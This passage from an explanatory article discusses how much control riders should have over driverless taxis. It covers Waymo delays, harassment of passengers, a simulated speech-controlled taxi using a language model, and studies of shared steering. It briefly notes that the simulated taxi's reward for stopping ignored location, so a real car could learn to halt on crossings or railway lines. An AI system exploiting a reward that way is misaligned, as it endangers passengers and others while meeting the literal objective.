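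For a rider waiting at a dark junction, "waiting for remote staff to confirm it is safe to go" would have been a faithful explanation, and it could have helped her choose between waiting and walking. But it would not have shortened the queue of requests, and Waymo's usual response times were a poor guide to how long she would wait that evening. In a 2024 help page, Waymo promised that roadside staff would arrive "within a few minutes" if a car could not continue. That may be realistic for one broken-down car, but it is harder when a blackout strands dozens.

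Passengers who face harassment may need the car to keep moving. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* describes nearly all of their tools as indirect. They can call for help, change the destination or ask the car to pull over, but a passenger would not want to stop while a stranger is chasing the car. Police dispatchers also have trouble sending officers to a moving vehicle. Under its 2024 guidance, Waymo might keep the car stationary until police arrived, which could leave a passenger beside the person threatening her.

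### A taxi that takes spoken requests

Besides explaining the car's decisions, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi's 2026 framework gives passengers some influence over the driving. Speech-recognition software turns a passenger's request into text. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, interprets the text as "drive faster", "drive more carefully" or "stop" and prompts the passenger to confirm. For example, "We're going to miss our train" might produce "You want me to drive faster, is this correct?"

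Once the passenger agrees, the software selects one of two driving policies, which are learned rules for choosing the next change of speed. Braoui and colleagues trained both by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards or penalties. Each policy can change the speed by up to 3 metres per second at a time. Both receive penalties for collisions and breaking traffic rules. The fast policy receives a larger reward for speed, and the careful one receives a penalty for jerky movements.

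The tests took place in a traffic simulator, and no passengers took part. Each policy drove 25 times, under five levels of traffic, without a collision. The careful policy stayed an average of about 6.4 seconds behind the vehicle in front, compared with 3.0 seconds for the fast one. The fast policy's average speed was only about 2.5% higher (4.51 against 4.40 metres per second), because both had to wait for the same lights and traffic. A passenger who asked to go faster would therefore get a more aggressive ride and arrive only slightly sooner.

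Stop requests are the most important ones to understand correctly. The language model interpreted 32 of 33 test requests correctly, but in the other case it mistook a request to stop for one to drive more carefully. Only 11 of the requests were to stop, so the true error rate for stop requests could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 41%. The confirmation question gives the passenger a chance to catch such a mistake, but at 30 km/h the car travels 25 metres during a three-second exchange.

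The experiment also left out the hard part of a pullover, which is finding a safe place to stop. The simulated car couldn't steer, so it responded to "stop" by halting in its lane. During training, it gained 2 points for standing still after a stop request and lost 50 for keeping its speed or accelerating. That part of the scoring didn't depend on where it stopped. A real car trained this way could learn to stop promptly on a pedestrian crossing or a railway line.

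Operators could still use one idea from the framework, which is to explain why the car is refusing or delaying a request. If a passenger has asked to stop and then sees the car pass an empty space, a message such as "That space is a bus stop; the next safe place is 200 metres ahead" (an invented example) would tell her why it didn't stop there and assure her that it had received her request.

### How much control should riders have?

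Most people in Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted a way to take over in an emergency. The simplest argument for giving riders more control is that the car may be making a mistake it can't detect. A rider who sees cones flying past the window has information that the driving system evidently lacks or has misinterpreted. A way out would protect her even if she didn't know what had failed. Having that option might also calm riders who never use it and make them more willing to stay in the car.

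But frightened people can choose badly. A rider who braked hard on a freeway because a lorry looked too close could cause the crash she feared. If she took the steering wheel, she would be taking over from a system with a good safety record. Slotkin cites Waymo's own figures, according to which, over more than 220 million miles, its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers on the same roads. Slotkin notes that peer-reviewed analyses reached similar conclusions. Jalopnik adds that passengers with direct control could order the car to do something illegal.

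The safety record is a strong argument against giving riders a steering wheel but a weaker one against letting them end the trip, because it reflects average driving, and riders are most likely to want to get out when the driving is unusual. An unnecessary stop on a quiet street takes only a few minutes, so there is little reason to question a rider's wish to leave. The danger lies mainly in where the car stops, so it makes sense to let the rider end the trip and let the car choose the place, as Waymo's button does. But a malfunctioning car may choose a bad place, which is a reason to alert a human as soon as a rider reports danger.

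Controls can also make riders think they have more influence than they do. A rider who thinks "Pull over" works like a brake may press it too late. A "faster" button that barely changes the arrival time might please riders for a while, but it would mislead them. Operators could avoid this by telling riders before the trip what each control does and how long it usually takes to work.

A car that seems to resist a person's wishes may be worse than one that offers no choice. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) studied 24 people aged 23 to 36 who supervised a partly automated car in virtual reality. On every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcycle without warning, and the driver had to prevent a crash. In one version, the driver and the automation turned the wheel together. In the other, the driver could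 take full control by turning the wheel firmly enough. The more the driver and the automation pulled against each other, the less the driver felt the car understood them. Drivers also said resistance to their steering reduced their sense of control. Riders don't have a duty to intervene, as these drivers did, but they might react similarly if a request to pull over seemed to have no effect.

### Comparing an explanation with a control

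These experiments can't establish whether a nervous rider benefits more from an explanation or a means of control. In the study by Du and colleagues, the car that asked for permission also described the situation, so participants got information and a veto together. George and colleagues compared two kinds of control without testing explanations, and Braoui and colleagues had no passengers whose anxiety they could measure.

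A direct test would need four groups of riders: one with explanations, one with a working pull-over button, one with both and one with neither. Some drives would have to include faults, so that researchers could see whether riders pressed the button at the right times. Anxiety ratings from before the first fault would be especially informative, because riders would have had little reason to press the button by then. Any difference between the groups with and without a button would therefore come from knowing it was there.
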